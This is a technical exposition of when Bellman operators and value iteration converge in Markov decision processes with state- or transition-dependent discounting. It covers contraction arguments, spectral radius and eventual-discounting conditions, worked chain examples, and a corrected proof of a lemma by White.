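# When Bellman operators converge under variable discounting

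## What is a Bellman operator, and what changes when the discount varies?

A Bellman operator is a rule for improving a guess about future reward. The guess assigns a number to every situation a decision-maker might face. The operator replaces each number with the reward of the next step plus the discounted number for the situation that step leads to. Richard Bellman built dynamic programming, the standard method for problems of repeated choice, on this rule in the 1950s. Reinforcement learning, in which a computer program learns to act from the rewards it receives, mostly works by approximating the rule. Repeating the rule leads to the correct numbers whenever the discount is a constant below one. If the discount can vary from step to step and can equal one on some steps, repeating the rule is no longer guaranteed to give the correct numbers, though it often still does.

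### Decision processes and values

A Markov decision process has a finite set of n states and a finite set A of actions. At each step the decision-maker, or agent, observes the state s and picks an action a. It then receives a reward and moves to state s' with probability P(s'|s,a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The expected reward for taking a in s is r(s,a).

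A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking each action a in each state s. Fixing a policy turns the process into a Markov chain with transition probabilities P_π(s,s') = Σ_a π(a|s) P(s'|s,a) and an expected reward r_π(s) in each state.

With a constant discount γ between zero and one, the return from time t is

G_t = R_{t+1} + γ R_{t+2} + γ² R_{t+3} + …

At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later is multiplied by 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If no reward exceeds R in absolute value, then summing the geometric series shows that the return is at most R/(1 − γ) in absolute value. The value v_π(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π, and the optimal value v∗(s) is the largest v_π(s) over all policies.

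The return has a recursive form, G_t = R_{t+1} + γ G_{t+1}, and the two operators come straight from it. The policy operator T_π takes any guess v, one number per state, to

(T_π v)(s) = r_π(s) + γ Σ P_π(s,s') v(s'),

where the sum runs over next states s'. The Bellman operator T uses the best action in place of the policy's action:

(T v)(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s') ].

Applying T_π k times to a guess v gives the expected payoff from following π for k steps and then collecting v as a final payment, discounted by γ^k. *Dynamic Programming* (Sargent and Stachurski, 2024) sets this as an exercise. The true value v_π is a fixed point of T_π, meaning that T_π leaves it unchanged. The value iteration algorithm starts from an arbitrary guess and applies T repeatedly.

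### Why a constant discount below one is enough

Measure the distance between two guesses u and v by the maximum norm ‖u − v‖, the largest gap |u(s) − v(s)| over all states. A map is a contraction if it shrinks every such distance by at least a fixed factor below one, called its modulus. For the policy operator the rewards cancel, and in every state s

|(T_π u)(s) − (T_π v)(s)| ≤ γ Σ P_π(s,s') |u(s') − v(s')| ≤ γ ‖u − v‖.

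The last step replaces each gap with the largest gap and uses the fact that the probabilities sum to one. Taking the maximum of the left-hand side over s gives ‖T_π u − T_π v‖ ≤ γ ‖u − v‖, so T_π is a contraction with modulus γ.

The proof for the Bellman operator also uses the fact that the maxima of two functions differ by no more than the largest difference between the functions: |max f(a) − max g(a)| ≤ max |f(a) − g(a)|. If a maximises f, then max f − max g is at most f(a) − g(a), and the same argument works with f and g swapped. Bounding the difference between the bracketed terms in the definition of T for each action, then applying this inequality, gives the same modulus γ.

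Banach's fixed point theorem does the rest. A contraction with modulus λ on the space of guesses has exactly one fixed point v̄, and after k applications the error obeys

‖T^k v − v̄‖ ≤ λ^k ‖v − v̄‖

from any starting guess v. The proof observes that successive iterates move by geometrically shrinking amounts, so they must converge, and that two distinct fixed points would contradict the shrinking.

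It remains to show that the fixed point v̄ of T is the optimal value v∗. Sargent and Stachurski do this in two steps. They first take a policy σ that chooses a maximising action in every state when v̄ is the guess. Then T_σ v̄ = T v̄ = v̄, so v̄ is the value of σ and cannot exceed v∗. The second step shows that v∗ cannot exceed v̄. For every policy π and every guess v, T_π v ≤ T v, and both operators preserve order, meaning that a guess that is higher everywhere produces an update at least as high everywhere. Iterating T_π from v̄ therefore keeps T_π^k v̄ at or below v̄, and since these iterates converge to v_π, v_π ≤ v̄ for every policy π. Hence v̄ = v∗, so v∗ is the only solution of the Bellman equation v = T v, value iteration converges to it, and σ is optimal from every state.

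The modulus γ also determines how fast value iteration converges. According to *Revisiting Value Iteration* (2025), Howard showed in 1960 that convergence is geometric at rate γ and that no better rate holds in the worst case. A single state that leads back to itself attains this rate, because there T v = r + γ v and each application multiplies the error by exactly γ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that the number of iterations needed for a given accuracy grows roughly like 1/(1 − γ). By the bound above, cutting the error by a factor of a thousand takes 66 iterations at γ = 0.9, 688 at 0.99 and 6,905 at 0.999, while at γ = 1 the bound doesn't guarantee any reduction.

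### Letting the discount depend on the transition

Now let the discount be a function γ(s,a,s') of the state, the action and the next state. White (2017), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this transition-based discount, with values between zero and one, so that one formula would cover many kinds of task. Write γ_{t+1} for γ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), the discount on the step from time t to time t+1. The powers of γ in the return become products:

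G_t = R_{t+1} + γ_{t+1} R_{t+2} + γ_{t+1} γ_{t+2} R_{t+3} + …

A step's discount multiplies the value of the next state but not the step's own reward. A discount of zero therefore excludes all later rewards, and a discount of one includes the next state's value in full. The discount can also be random given the transition (s,a,s'), but White shows that only its average for each transition enters the value equations.

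Several unrelated needs lead to discounts of this kind.

- **Ends of episodes.** A game or a delivery finishes, and a discount of zero on the finishing step stops rewards from the next round counting towards this one.
- **Options.** An option is a temporary sub-policy that stops in state s' with probability β(s'). White recovers it by setting γ(s,a,s') = 1 − β(s').
- **General value functions.** These are predictions in the form of a value, such as the chance that a robot taxi will hit a wall. The discount drops to zero on any move that leaves the taxi where it was.
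- **Interest rates.** A firm that faces rate r_t discounts next period's profit by 1/(1 + r_t), and rates move.

Axioms of rational preference can produce variable discounts as well.

For a fixed policy, collect the discounts and the probabilities into the discounted transition matrix

P_γ(s,s') = Σ π(a|s) P(s'|s,a) γ(s,a,s'),

summed over actions. The policy operator is then T_π v = r_π + P_γ v. The Bellman operator becomes

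(T v)(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + Σ P(s'|s,a) γ(s,a,s') v(s') ].

Repeating the contraction proof with these definitions gives

|(T_π u)(s) − (T_π v)(s)| ≤ Σ P_γ(s,s') |u(s') − v(s')| ≤ [ Σ P_γ(s,s') ] ‖u − v‖.

The proof can fail at the bracketed term, which is the sum of row s of P_γ, or the expected discount on the next step from s. With a constant discount, every row sums to γ. With a variable discount, the row sums can differ, and the largest one replaces γ as the modulus. If it is below one, the previous argument still holds. Individual transitions can then have a discount of one, as long as the expected discount from each state is below one (for T, from each state and action).

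If some state has only undiscounted transitions, its row sums to one, and the inequality shows only that distances do not grow. No estimate in the same norm can improve on this. If u exceeds v by exactly 1 in every state, then T_π u also exceeds T_π v by 1 in the undiscounted state, so the distance does not shrink.

Both operators still preserve order because the discounts are nonnegative, and the inequality about maxima still holds because it doesn't involve the discount. But Banach's theorem no longer applies, so we lose the guarantee that a fixed point exists, that it is unique, and that iteration reaches it. All three can fail. For example, if a single state leads back to itself with discount one, then T v = r + v. This operator has no fixed point if r is nonzero, and every number is a fixed point if r is zero.

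Sargent and Stachurski note that the usual theory carries over easily when all the discount factors stay below a single bound less than one, but they consider this assumption too strict for many applications. For example, real interest rates are sometimes negative, which makes the discount factor 1/(1 + r_t) greater than one. Sargent and Stachurski instead use the spectral radius of P_γ, which is the long-run growth rate of its powers.

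### Which state sets the discount

The discount depends on different variables in different papers, so copying a formula from one paper to another can change the problem. Three conventions are common.

The discount may depend on the current state, as γ(s). It then factors out of the sum over next states, so the row sum for s is γ(s). *AdaGamma* (2026) uses this form with a "soft" policy operator, which adds a bonus for random behaviour. The bonus is the same for both guesses, so it cancels when one result is subtracted from the other, and the operator is a contraction in the maximum norm with modulus below one. Economists often let an outside process, such as the interest rate, set the discount. In *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting* (2019), the discount is β(Z_t), where Z_t is a Markov process.

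Much of the reinforcement learning literature before White made the discount depend on the next state, as γ(s'). The difference from the current-state convention matters most when the discount is zero. If γ(s) = 0, the last reward that counts is the one for leaving s under the current-state convention and the one for entering s under the next-state convention.

A transition-based discount includes both as special cases. Sargent and Stachurski write it as β(x,a,x'), where x is the state. *Perov's Contraction Principle and Dynamic Programming with Stochastic Discounting* (2021) uses a narrower version, β_ij, in which the discount depends on an outside state's move from i to j.

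### A three-state chain

White illustrates the difference with a chain of three states, s1, s2 and s3, and two actions. "Right" moves the agent from s1 to s2 and from s2 to s3, and from s3 it completes the task and returns the agent to s1 for a new attempt. "Left" moves the agent from s3 to s2 and from s2 to s1, and in s1 it leaves the agent where it is. Every step has reward −1, and every discount is 1 except γ(s3, right, s1), which is 0.

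The best policy always goes right. Its values from s1, s2 and s3 are −3, −2 and −1, the negatives of the numbers of steps to completion. White also considers a policy that goes right with probability 0.75 in every state. Its discounted transition matrix has rows (0.25, 0.75, 0), (0.25, 0, 0.75) and (0, 0.25, 0). Solving v = r_π + P_γ v gives values of about −5.04, −3.70 and −1.93. The first two rows sum to one, so the one-step contraction proof fails for this policy, but its values are still finite.

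If we apply the always-right policy's operator to two initial guesses, 0 everywhere and 10 everywhere, the results still differ by 10 at s1 and s2 after one application, and by 10 at s1 alone after two. After three, both equal the correct values, so the maximum gap stays at 10 for two applications and then drops to 0. By contrast, a policy that always goes left from s1 collects −1 forever without reaching the zero discount, so its value at s1 is minus infinity.

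If only states can carry discounts, the zero must go on a state, and each choice misrepresents part of the task. With next-state discounts, γ(s1) = 0 correctly ends the episode when the agent goes right from s3. But it also ends the episode when the agent goes left from s2, which gives that action a value of −1 instead of the correct −1 + v(s1), or about −6.04 under White's policy. Setting γ(s3) = 0 instead ends the episode one step early, on arrival at s3, and lets the step that completes the task continue into the next attempt. With current-state discounts, γ(s3) = 0 correctly ends the episode when the agent goes right from s3, but also ends it when the agent goes left.

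The table shows how much damage this does by giving the optimal value and best action in each state for each version.

| State | Zero on the transition from s3 to s1 | Zero on entering s1 | Zero on entering s3 | Zero on leaving s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | −3, right | −1, left | −2, right | −3, right |
| s2 | −2, right | −1, left | −1, right | −2, right |
| s3 | −1, right | −1, right | −2, left | −1, either |

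If the discount is zero on entering s1, an agent that starts at s1 stays there forever, because each step that keeps it there counts as a completed episode. If the discount is zero on entering s3, the agent moves back and forth between s2 and s3 and never finishes. If the discount is zero on leaving s3, the values look right, but moving back and forth between s2 and s3 is still tied for the best policy.

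White found this behaviour in a larger problem, in which a taxi must collect a passenger on a small grid and deliver them. Each step has a reward of −1, except for a successful pickup or drop-off, and turns carry a small extra penalty, which is larger with the passenger aboard. She used a low discount to make the pickup a subgoal. A discount of 0.1 on the pickup transition, with 0.99 elsewhere, gave the optimal route, with a total reward of −7.7. A discount of 0 gave −8, because the taxi's route to the passenger didn't account for the turns needed afterwards. When White put the zero on the state "at the pickup point with the passenger aboard", the taxi never delivered anyone. It kept driving away and coming back, because each return cut off the later penalties.

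### Converting transition discounts into state discounts

Adding states fixes the problem, and the chain needs only one, s4. Going right from s3 now leads to s4, which leads to s1. With next-state discounts of γ(s4) = 0 and 1 for all other states, the step into s4 ends the episode, and entering s1 from s2 no longer does. The older textbook approach is to add an absorbing state, where the agent stays forever and receives zero reward. This gives the same values, but something outside the model must then move the agent back to the start for another attempt.

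White proves that the repair always works. For every triple (s,a,s') she adds a state f that stands for that transition. Taking a in s leads to f with probability P(s'|s,a) and pays the original reward. From f the process moves to s' with certainty and pays nothing. The discount on entering f is γ(s,a,s'), and the discount on entering any original state is 1. Writing v' for the values in the enlarged process, v'(f) = v'(s'), and substituting this into the equation for an original state gives

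v'(s) = r_π(s) + Σ π(a|s) P(s'|s,a) γ(s,a,s') v'(s'),

summed over actions and next states. This is the original value equation, so the values agree on the original states. The long-run share of time in each original state also agrees, once one drops the added states and rescales.

The construction adds up to |A|n² states to the original n. For the chain, this means 21 states instead of three if one adds a state even for transitions that never occur. The added states also depend on the discount function, so an agent that learns many value functions from one stream of experience may need a different state space for each. If the learner estimates values from features of states, the designer must also choose features for the added states, which do not exist in the original problem, and a poor choice can distort the estimates for the original states. White concludes that transition-based discounting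 is strictly preferable, although the two forms can represent the same tasks.

The conversion preserves the task and its values, but it can break the one-step convergence proof. Suppose γ(s,a,s') = 0.9 for every transition. In the original process, both operators are contractions with modulus 0.9. In the enlarged process, each step from an added state f back to an original state has discount 1, so the row for f sums to one and the one-step proof fails. Two successive applications still contract by a factor of 0.9, because every second step enters an added state.

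## When does a fixed policy have a finite value?

The one-step proof fails when a row of P_γ sums to one, but that sum depends only on the next discount. Whether a policy has a finite value depends on the product of the discounts along a long path, and the powers of P_γ give its expected size.

### The value as a series

Start in state s and follow π. The reward on step k + 1 enters the return multiplied by the first k discounts, and its expected contribution is

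E_s[γ_1 γ_2 ⋯ γ_k R_{k+1}] = (P_γ^k r_π)(s).

The proof is by induction on k. For k = 0 the formula is the definition of r_π. To go from k to k + 1, condition on the first transition. It contributes a discount γ(s,a,s') and leaves a path with k further discounts that starts from s', so averaging over a and s' multiplies P_γ^k r_π by P_γ. Sargent and Stachurski prove the formula for strictly positive discounts, but the induction works just as well with the zeros that end episodes. Adding up the contributions gives

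v_π = r_π + P_γ r_π + P_γ² r_π + … = Σ P_γ^k r_π.

If every reward is one, the formula gives the expected product of the first k discounts from s. This is (P_γ^k 1)(s), where 1 is the vector of ones, or equivalently the sum of row s of P_γ^k. We write ℓ_k for the largest row sum. Since T_π^k u − T_π^k v = P_γ^k (u − v), applying the policy operator k times multiplies the maximum gap between two guesses u and v by at most ℓ_k. A gap that is the same in every state attains this bound.

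### Four equivalent conditions

For a fixed policy, the following conditions are equivalent.

1. The series Σ P_γ^k r converges for every reward vector r.
2. The spectral radius ρ(P_γ) is below one.
3. Eventual discounting holds: for some k, the expected product of the first k discounts is below one from every starting state, so ℓ_k < 1.
4. The policy operator is a contraction in some weighted maximum norm ‖v‖_w, the largest value of |v(s)|/w(s) over states for fixed positive weights w(s).

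The proof is a cycle of implications. For one of them, suppose the series converges for every reward vector, and take r = 1. The terms of a convergent series tend to zero, so P_γ^k 1 tends to zero. Because there are finitely many states, some k makes every entry of P_γ^k 1 less than one, which is eventual discounting.

Now suppose eventual discounting holds. Whatever state a path has reached after j steps, the next k discounts have an expected product of at most ℓ_k, so ℓ_{j+k} ≤ ℓ_j ℓ_k. Once some ℓ_k is below one, ℓ_{2k} is at most ℓ_k², ℓ_{3k} is at most ℓ_k³, and so on. The sum

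w = 1 + P_γ 1 + P_γ² 1 + …

is therefore finite. Its entry w(s) is the expected discounted number of steps from s under this policy, where each step counts for the product of the discounts before it. Every entry is at least one, and w = 1 + P_γ w. For any two guesses u and v,

|P_γ (u − v)|(s) ≤ ‖u − v‖_w (P_γ w)(s) = ‖u − v‖_w (w(s) − 1).

Dividing by w(s) shows that T_π is a contraction in the norm weighted by w, with modulus 1 − 1/max w.

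Next, suppose T_π is a contraction with modulus λ < 1 for some weights w. Applying T_π to two value functions that differ by w gives P_γ w ≤ λ w. If x is an eigenvector of P_γ with eigenvalue μ, then |μ| |x(s)| ≤ (P_γ |x|)(s) ≤ λ ‖x‖_w w(s) in every state s. Hence |μ| ≤ λ for every eigenvalue, so ρ(P_γ) ≤ λ < 1.

Gelfand's formula, which states that ℓ_k^{1/k} tends to ρ(P_γ) as k grows, completes the cycle of implications. If ρ(P_γ) < 1, then for any β between ρ(P_γ) and one there is a constant C with ℓ_k ≤ C β^k for all k. A geometric series then bounds Σ P_γ^k r, so the series converges for every r. Its sum is (I − P_γ)^{-1} r, the only solution of v = r + P_γ v. The same bound lets us exchange the expectation and the infinite sum in the definition of the value. The argument doesn't require individual discounts to be at most one, so all four conditions remain equivalent when some discounts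 exceed one.

The first condition covers every reward vector because a policy can have a finite value for a particular vector even when ρ(P_γ) ≥ 1. For example, a policy that never earns anything has value zero whatever the discounts are. When every reward is strictly positive, however, Sargent and Stachurski show that v = r + P_γ v has a positive solution only if ρ(P_γ) < 1. Their proof takes a nonnegative left eigenvector e of P_γ, with e P_γ = ρ e, and multiplies the equation by e to get (1 − ρ) e·v = e·r. Both e·r and e·v are positive, so ρ < 1. By a change of sign, a policy that pays −1 on every step has finite values exactly when ρ(P_γ) < 1, and those values are −w.

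*Perov's Contraction Principle and Dynamic Programming with Stochastic Discounting* uses the same eigenvector argument to determine when a share's price–dividend ratio is finite. Each matrix entry is the product of a transition probability, the discount factor and the dividend growth factor. The ratio is finite if and only if the matrix has a spectral radius below one.

### What the spectral radius averages

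By Gelfand's formula, ρ(P_γ) is a long-run geometric average of the discount per step, from the worst starting state. If the discounts are independent across periods and have the same mean, the expected product of k discounts is the k-th power of that mean, so ρ(P_γ) equals the mean.

When high discounts tend to follow high discounts, the average rises above the mean, because the expected product of two successive discounts is the square of the mean plus their covariance. *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting* introduced eventual discounting to replace the condition that the discount is below one, and proved that it is equivalent to the spectral radius condition when an outside process drives the discount. The paper also calculates the effect of this persistence in a published model of household saving, where the discount has mean 0.944 and a correlation of 0.992 between periods.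 With the process reduced to 15 states, ρ is 0.9469, which is only slightly above the mean because the discount barely fluctuates.

If the policy can reach every state from every other, the starting state doesn't matter in the long run, and we can average over starting states instead of taking the worst. Otherwise the average can be misleading. Suppose state A leads to itself with probability 0.9 and to B with probability 0.1, both with discount one, while B leads only to itself with discount 0.5. The process eventually stays in B, where the discount is 0.5. But the discounted transition matrix has rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0, 0.5), and its spectral radius is 0.9 because a path can stay in A, undiscounted, for a long time.

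Sargent and Stachurski give a shortcut for large problems. Suppose the state consists of two independent parts, such as an interest rate and a measure of local demand, and the discount depends only on the first. The expected product of discounts then depends only on the starting value of the first part, so the small matrix for that part has the same spectral radius as the full one. With ten interest rates and a thousand levels of demand, a 10 × 10 matrix replaces a 10,000 × 10,000 one.

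### Contracting in several steps

Eventual discounting makes T_π a multi-step contraction in the ordinary maximum norm, because T_π^k is a contraction if ℓ_k < 1. As in the one-step case, T_π then has a unique fixed point, and its iterates converge to it. By Banach's theorem, T_π^k has a single fixed point v̄. Since T_π and T_π^k commute, T_π v̄ is also a fixed point of T_π^k and must equal v̄. To prove convergence, we split the iterates T_π^n v into k subsequences according to the remainder when n is divided by k. Each subsequence consists of repeated applications of T_π^k and so converges to v̄, which means the whole sequence does too.

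Whether an operator contracts in one step depends on the norm. But on a finite set of states, an operator that eventually contracts in one norm does so in every norm, although the number of steps can differ. Sargent and Stachurski set the proof as an exercise. The weights w constructed above turn a multi-step contraction in the maximum norm into a one-step contraction.

*Perov's Contraction Principle* measures distance with a vector containing the gap at each state, so there is no need to search for k or choose weights. The inequality |T_π u − T_π v| ≤ P_γ |u − v| then has the form of an ordinary contraction, with the matrix P_γ in place of the modulus and the condition ρ(P_γ) < 1 in place of a modulus below one. After k applications, the error is at most a constant times β^k for any β above ρ(P_γ).

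Other weights improve on the modulus 1 − 1/max w. For any λ between ρ(P_γ) and one, the sum w_λ = Σ (P_γ/λ)^k 1 is finite and satisfies P_γ w_λ = λ (w_λ − 1) ≤ λ w_λ, so T_π contracts with modulus λ in the norm weighted by w_λ. The modulus can thus be arbitrarily close to ρ, but it can't always equal ρ. For example, suppose A leads to itself or to B with probability 0.5 each, undiscounted, and B leads to itself with discount 0.5. The spectral radius is 0.5, but a modulus of 0.5 would require 0.5 w(A) + 0.5 w(B) ≤ 0.5 w(A), which no positive w(B) satisfies. The expected product of k discounts from A is (k + 1) 0.5^k. Because of the factor k + 1, the error bound requires a β strictly above ρ.

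### A graph test for discounts of at most one

When no discount exceeds one, we can decide whether ρ(P_γ) < 1 without computing an eigenvalue. Call a set of states closed if the policy never leaves it. Then ρ(P_γ) < 1 if and only if every closed set contains a transition that has positive probability under the policy and a discount below one.

One direction is immediate. If a closed set contains only undiscounted transitions, the discount product stays at 1 along every path that starts there, so ℓ_k = 1 for all k.

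For the other direction, consider the row sums of successive powers:

(P_γ^{k+1} 1)(s) = Σ P_γ(s,s') (P_γ^k 1)(s').

The weights P_γ(s,s') add up to at most one, and the numbers they multiply are at most one, so the result is below one exactly when row s of P_γ sums to less than one or the policy can move with positive discount to some s' whose k-step sum is already below one. Each application of P_γ therefore extends the shortfall to states one transition further back. The set of states reachable from any s is closed, so if every closed set contains a discounted transition, every state has a path to a state whose row sums to less than one. The k-step sums then fall below one at every state once k is large enough.

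Azimzadeh (2017), in *A fast and stable test to check if a weakly diagonally dominant …*, used this argument to count exactly how many applications of T_π are needed for a contraction. Let m be the largest number of transitions that any state needs to reach the nearest state whose row sums to less than one. Then ℓ_k = 1 for k ≤ m and ℓ_k < 1 for k > m. A shortest path never visits a state twice, so m is at most n − 1. If n applications of T_π don't contract in the maximum norm, no number of applications will. The test's running time is proportional to n when each state has few successors and to n² when each has many. An earlier test takes time proportional to n³ but covers a wider class of matrices.

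White's conversion to state discounts doubles the number of applications needed for a contraction in the maximum norm, from m + 1 to 2(m + 1), because each original step becomes two and the worst starting point is now an added state.

The test depends only on which transitions are possible and which are discounted, so it doesn't distinguish a moderate value from an enormous one. For example, a single state that always returns to itself passes the test if its discount is 0.999 on one step in a million, on average, and 1 on all others. Its row sum is 1 − 10⁻⁹, so a reward of 1 per step gives it a value of one billion.

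### White's lemma on irreducible chains

A chain is irreducible if every state can be reached from every other. Its only closed set is then the whole state space, so the graph test requires only one discounted transition anywhere in the chain. White states this as Lemma 3, which gives ρ(P_γ) < 1 whenever the policy makes some transition with discount below one. She uses the lemma to show that the inverse matrices in her learning theory exist.

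The lemma is true for irreducible chains, but White's proof has a gap. She starts with P_π, whose spectral radius is one, and lowers one entry. The new matrix has a unit-length eigenvector x for its spectral radius, and the quadratic form xᵀP_π x is strictly larger than that spectral radius. She then bounds xᵀP_π x by one, citing the Courant–Fischer principle that the largest eigenvalue is the maximum of the quadratic form over unit vectors. That principle holds for symmetric matrices, which transition matrices rarely are.

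The bound fails in a two-state example. From either state, the policy moves to the first state with probability 0.9 and to the second with probability 0.1. Every move has a discount of one except the move from the second state to the first, whose discount of 4/9 lowers its matrix entry from 0.9 to 0.4. The new spectral radius is about 0.947, consistent with the lemma, but x is proportional to (1, 0.472), and xᵀP_π x is about 1.14.

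The monotonicity part of the Perron–Frobenius theorem, the standard theorem on the eigenvalues of nonnegative matrices, supplies a sound proof. Let d be the stationary distribution of P_π, the row vector of long-run shares of time in each state, so that d P_π = d. Irreducibility makes every entry of d positive. The theorem also provides a nonzero vector x with nonnegative entries and P_γ x = ρ x. No entry of P_γ exceeds the matching entry of P_π, so

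ρ d·x = d P_γ x ≤ d P_π x = d·x,

and hence ρ ≤ 1. Suppose ρ = 1. Then x = P_γ x ≤ P_π x in every state, while x and P_π x have the same average under d. Since d gives positive weight to every state, x = P_π x. In an irreducible chain only constant vectors satisfy this, so x is a positive constant. But then P_γ x = x says that every row of P_γ sums to one, which contradicts the existence of a discounted transition. So ρ < 1. The proof allows discounts of zero, even where they cut the graph of P_γ into pieces. Azimzadeh's corollary for irreducible matrices does not cover that case directly, because it requires P_γ itself to be irreducible, but his general test does.

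Irreducibility also matters. White's proof uses it, although she states only the assumption that the chain has a unique stationary distribution. Suppose the first of two states leads to the second with discount 0.5, and the second leads to itself with discount 1. The stationary distribution is unique, with all its weight on the second state, and the policy makes a discounted transition. But ρ = 1 because the second state is a closed set without discounting. When the stationary distribution is unique but some states are only visited for a while, ρ < 1 requires a discounted transition from a state that the chain keeps revisiting.

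### The three-state chain

White's chain, with "right" chosen with probability 0.75 in every state, illustrates these results numerically. In its matrix P_γ, only the row for s3 sums to less than one. Reaching s3 takes at least one step from s2 and two from s1, so m = 2, and by Azimzadeh's count there should first be a contraction after three applications. The table gives the expected product of the first k discounts. Since every discount in this chain is zero or one, these values are also the probabilities that the task is unfinished after k steps.

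| k | From s1 | From s2 | From s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.438 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.578 | 0.438 | 0.109 |
| 4 | 0.473 | 0.227 | 0.109 |
| 5 | 0.288 | 0.200 | 0.057 |
| 6 | 0.222 | 0.115 | 0.050 |

The largest entry in each row is ℓ_k. It is one for k = 1 and k = 2, since finishing from s1 takes at least three steps, and drops to about 0.58 at k = 3. Summing each column over all k ≥ 1 and adding one for k = 0 gives the expected numbers of steps to completion, about 5.04, 3.70 and 1.93. Every reward is −1, so the policy's values are the negatives of these numbers.

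The eigenvalues of P_γ solve λ³ − λ²/4 − 3λ/8 + 3/64 = 0, which gives about 0.69, 0.12 and −0.56. The spectral radius ρ is therefore about 0.69, and in the long run each application of T_π multiplies the error by roughly this factor. The guaranteed rate depends on the norm. In the maximum norm, three applications multiply the error by at most 0.58, or about 0.83 per application. Weighting the norm by the expected numbers of steps makes T_π a one-step contraction with modulus 1 − 1/5.04, or about 0.80. The best weights are the entries of the eigenvector for ρ, in the proportions 1.69, 1 and 0.36, which give a modulus of exactly ρ.

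The chain also shows that passing the graph test does not bound the value. If "right" has probability p in every state, the value equations give an expected 1/p³ + 2/p steps from s1. The chain passes the test for every positive p, but the expected number of steps is 12 at p = 0.5 and 1,020 at p = 0.1. At p = 0 the agent never leaves s1 once it gets there, so s1 becomes a closed set without discounting and ρ rises to one.

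### What happens when the spectral radius is one

If discounts are at most one, ρ(P_γ) = 1 means that some closed set of states has no discounting. The chain is irreducible inside a smallest such set, and we now let d be its stationary distribution there. Restricting v = r_π + P_γ v to this set and multiplying by d gives d·v = d·r_π + d·v, so a finite solution requires d·r_π, the average reward per step in the set, to be zero. If the average is nonzero, the expected total reward over k steps grows roughly like k times the average, and the value is plus or minus infinity. For example, the policy that always goes left has an average reward of −1 in s1, so its value there is minus infinity.

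If the average reward is zero, the equation has infinitely many solutions. Azimzadeh's proof that I − P_γ is singular in this case shows how they differ. Let U be the set of states from which the policy never reaches a discounted transition. Let z(s) = 1 for s in U. For every other state, let z(s) be the expected product of the discounts until the path enters U, counting paths that never enter U as zero. Then P_γ z = z, so adding any multiple of z to a solution gives another solution.

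Consider two states with rewards 1 and −1, where the next state is equally likely to be either and nothing is discounted. The policy operator adds each state's reward to the average of the two current values. Iteration from (0, 0) converges to (1, −1) after one step, but iteration from (10, 10) converges to (11, 9), so the limit depends on the initial guess. The series Σ P_γ^k r_π converges to (1, −1), although the undiscounted return along an actual path never converges. If the two states instead alternate with certainty, the series does not converge either, because its partial sums from the first state keep switching between 1 and 0. The Bellman equation still has the solutions (c + 1, c) for every number c.

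The textbook absorbing state is another closed set without discounting if its self-transition has discount 1. Adding such a state to the three-state chain gives a four-state matrix with ρ = 1, although the policy's values are finite. No transition in the new chain is discounted, so adding 10 to all four values gives another solution of the equation, and iteration converges to that solution if the initial guess at the absorbing state is 10. Fixing the absorbing state's value at zero makes the solution unique, because the remaining three states have the earlier matrix P_γ, whose spectral radius is 0.69.

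## When does choosing the best action preserve convergence?

For a fixed policy, the powers of a single matrix P_γ determine whether iteration converges. The best actions can change each time we apply the Bellman operator, so its convergence depends on products of different matrices. These products may fail to shrink even if every matrix has a spectral radius below one.

Two states are enough to show this. Under policy A, state 1 leads to state 2 with discount one, and state 2 has discount zero. Under policy B, state 1 has discount zero, and state 2 leads to state 1 with discount one. An agent following either policy reaches a discount of zero within two steps, so both matrices have spectral radius zero. But an agent that starts in state 1 and alternates between A and B, beginning with A, has a discount of one at every step.

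A stationary policy, which follows the same rule at every step, can do the same thing by taking A's action in state 1 and B's action in state 2. Its spectral radius is one. The agent chooses separately in each state, so every combination of this kind is also a policy. With finitely many states and actions, the Bellman operator therefore converges if every stationary policy, including these combinations, has a spectral radius below one.

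### A common weight

Bertsekas (2016), in *Affine Monotonic and Risk-Sensitive Models in Dynamic Programming*, calls a policy contractive if its matrix has spectral radius below one. He remarks, without proof, that if every policy is contractive, then T and all the policy operators contract in the same weighted maximum norm. For stochastic shortest path problems, where the corresponding condition is that every policy is proper, he traces the result to a paper by Veinott, who credited it to A. J. Hoffman.

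The proof needs a weight that works for all policies at once. For a nonnegative function h, define

(M h)(s) = max over a of Σ P(s'|s,a) γ(s,a,s') h(s').

M is the Bellman operator without the rewards. The weight w solves w = 1 + M w, and w(s) is the largest expected discounted number of steps that any policy can achieve from s.

To show that a solution exists, we start with any deterministic policy σ₀, with matrix P₀. Its expected discounted numbers of steps w₀ are finite because σ₀ is contractive, and they satisfy w₀ = 1 + P₀ w₀. Let σ₁ choose an action in each state that attains the maximum in M w₀. Then 1 + P₁ w₀ ≥ w₀, so the iterates of h ↦ 1 + P₁ h starting from w₀ never decrease. Because σ₁ is also contractive, they converge to its expected discounted numbers of steps w₁, and so w₁ ≥ w₀ in every state. If w₁ = w₀, then w₀ = 1 + M w₀ and we have found w. Otherwise at least one entry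 has increased, and we repeat the step from σ₁. No entry decreases at any step, so no policy can occur twice, and the procedure stops because there are finitely many policies.

For any two guesses u and v, the inequality about maxima now gives |T u − T v| ≤ M |u − v| in every state. Since M w = w − 1, the weighting argument for a single policy works with M in place of P_γ, and it gives

‖T u − T v‖_w ≤ (1 − 1/max w) ‖u − v‖_w.

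With a constant discount γ, the weight is 1/(1 − γ) in every state, so the factor is 1 − (1 − γ) = γ, as it should be.

Every policy operator satisfies the same inequality with the same weight, because P_γ w ≤ M w. This includes randomised policies, whose matrix rows are averages of the rows for deterministic policies. The discounting therefore still applies when an agent changes policy from step to step.

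Banach's theorem now applies to T, and the rest of the argument for a constant discount carries over. Sargent and Stachurski assume that every policy is contractive and show that v∗ is the only solution of the Bellman equation and that a policy is optimal exactly when it picks maximising actions for v∗. They also show that policy iteration, which alternates between computing a policy's value and improving the policy, finds an optimal policy in finitely many steps. Their proof uses multi-step contractions and doesn't need a common weight, but the weight gives an explicit convergence rate. Weighted norms of this kind also appear in convergence proofs for Q-learning.

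The condition is also necessary for this kind of contraction. If T contracts with factor λ in the maximum norm for some positive weights w', then T(t w') − T(0) ≤ λ t w' for every t > 0. Dividing by t and letting t grow removes the rewards and leaves M w' ≤ λ w', so every policy has a spectral radius of at most λ. If even one policy is not contractive, T is not a contraction in any weighted maximum norm, though iterating it may still converge for particular rewards.

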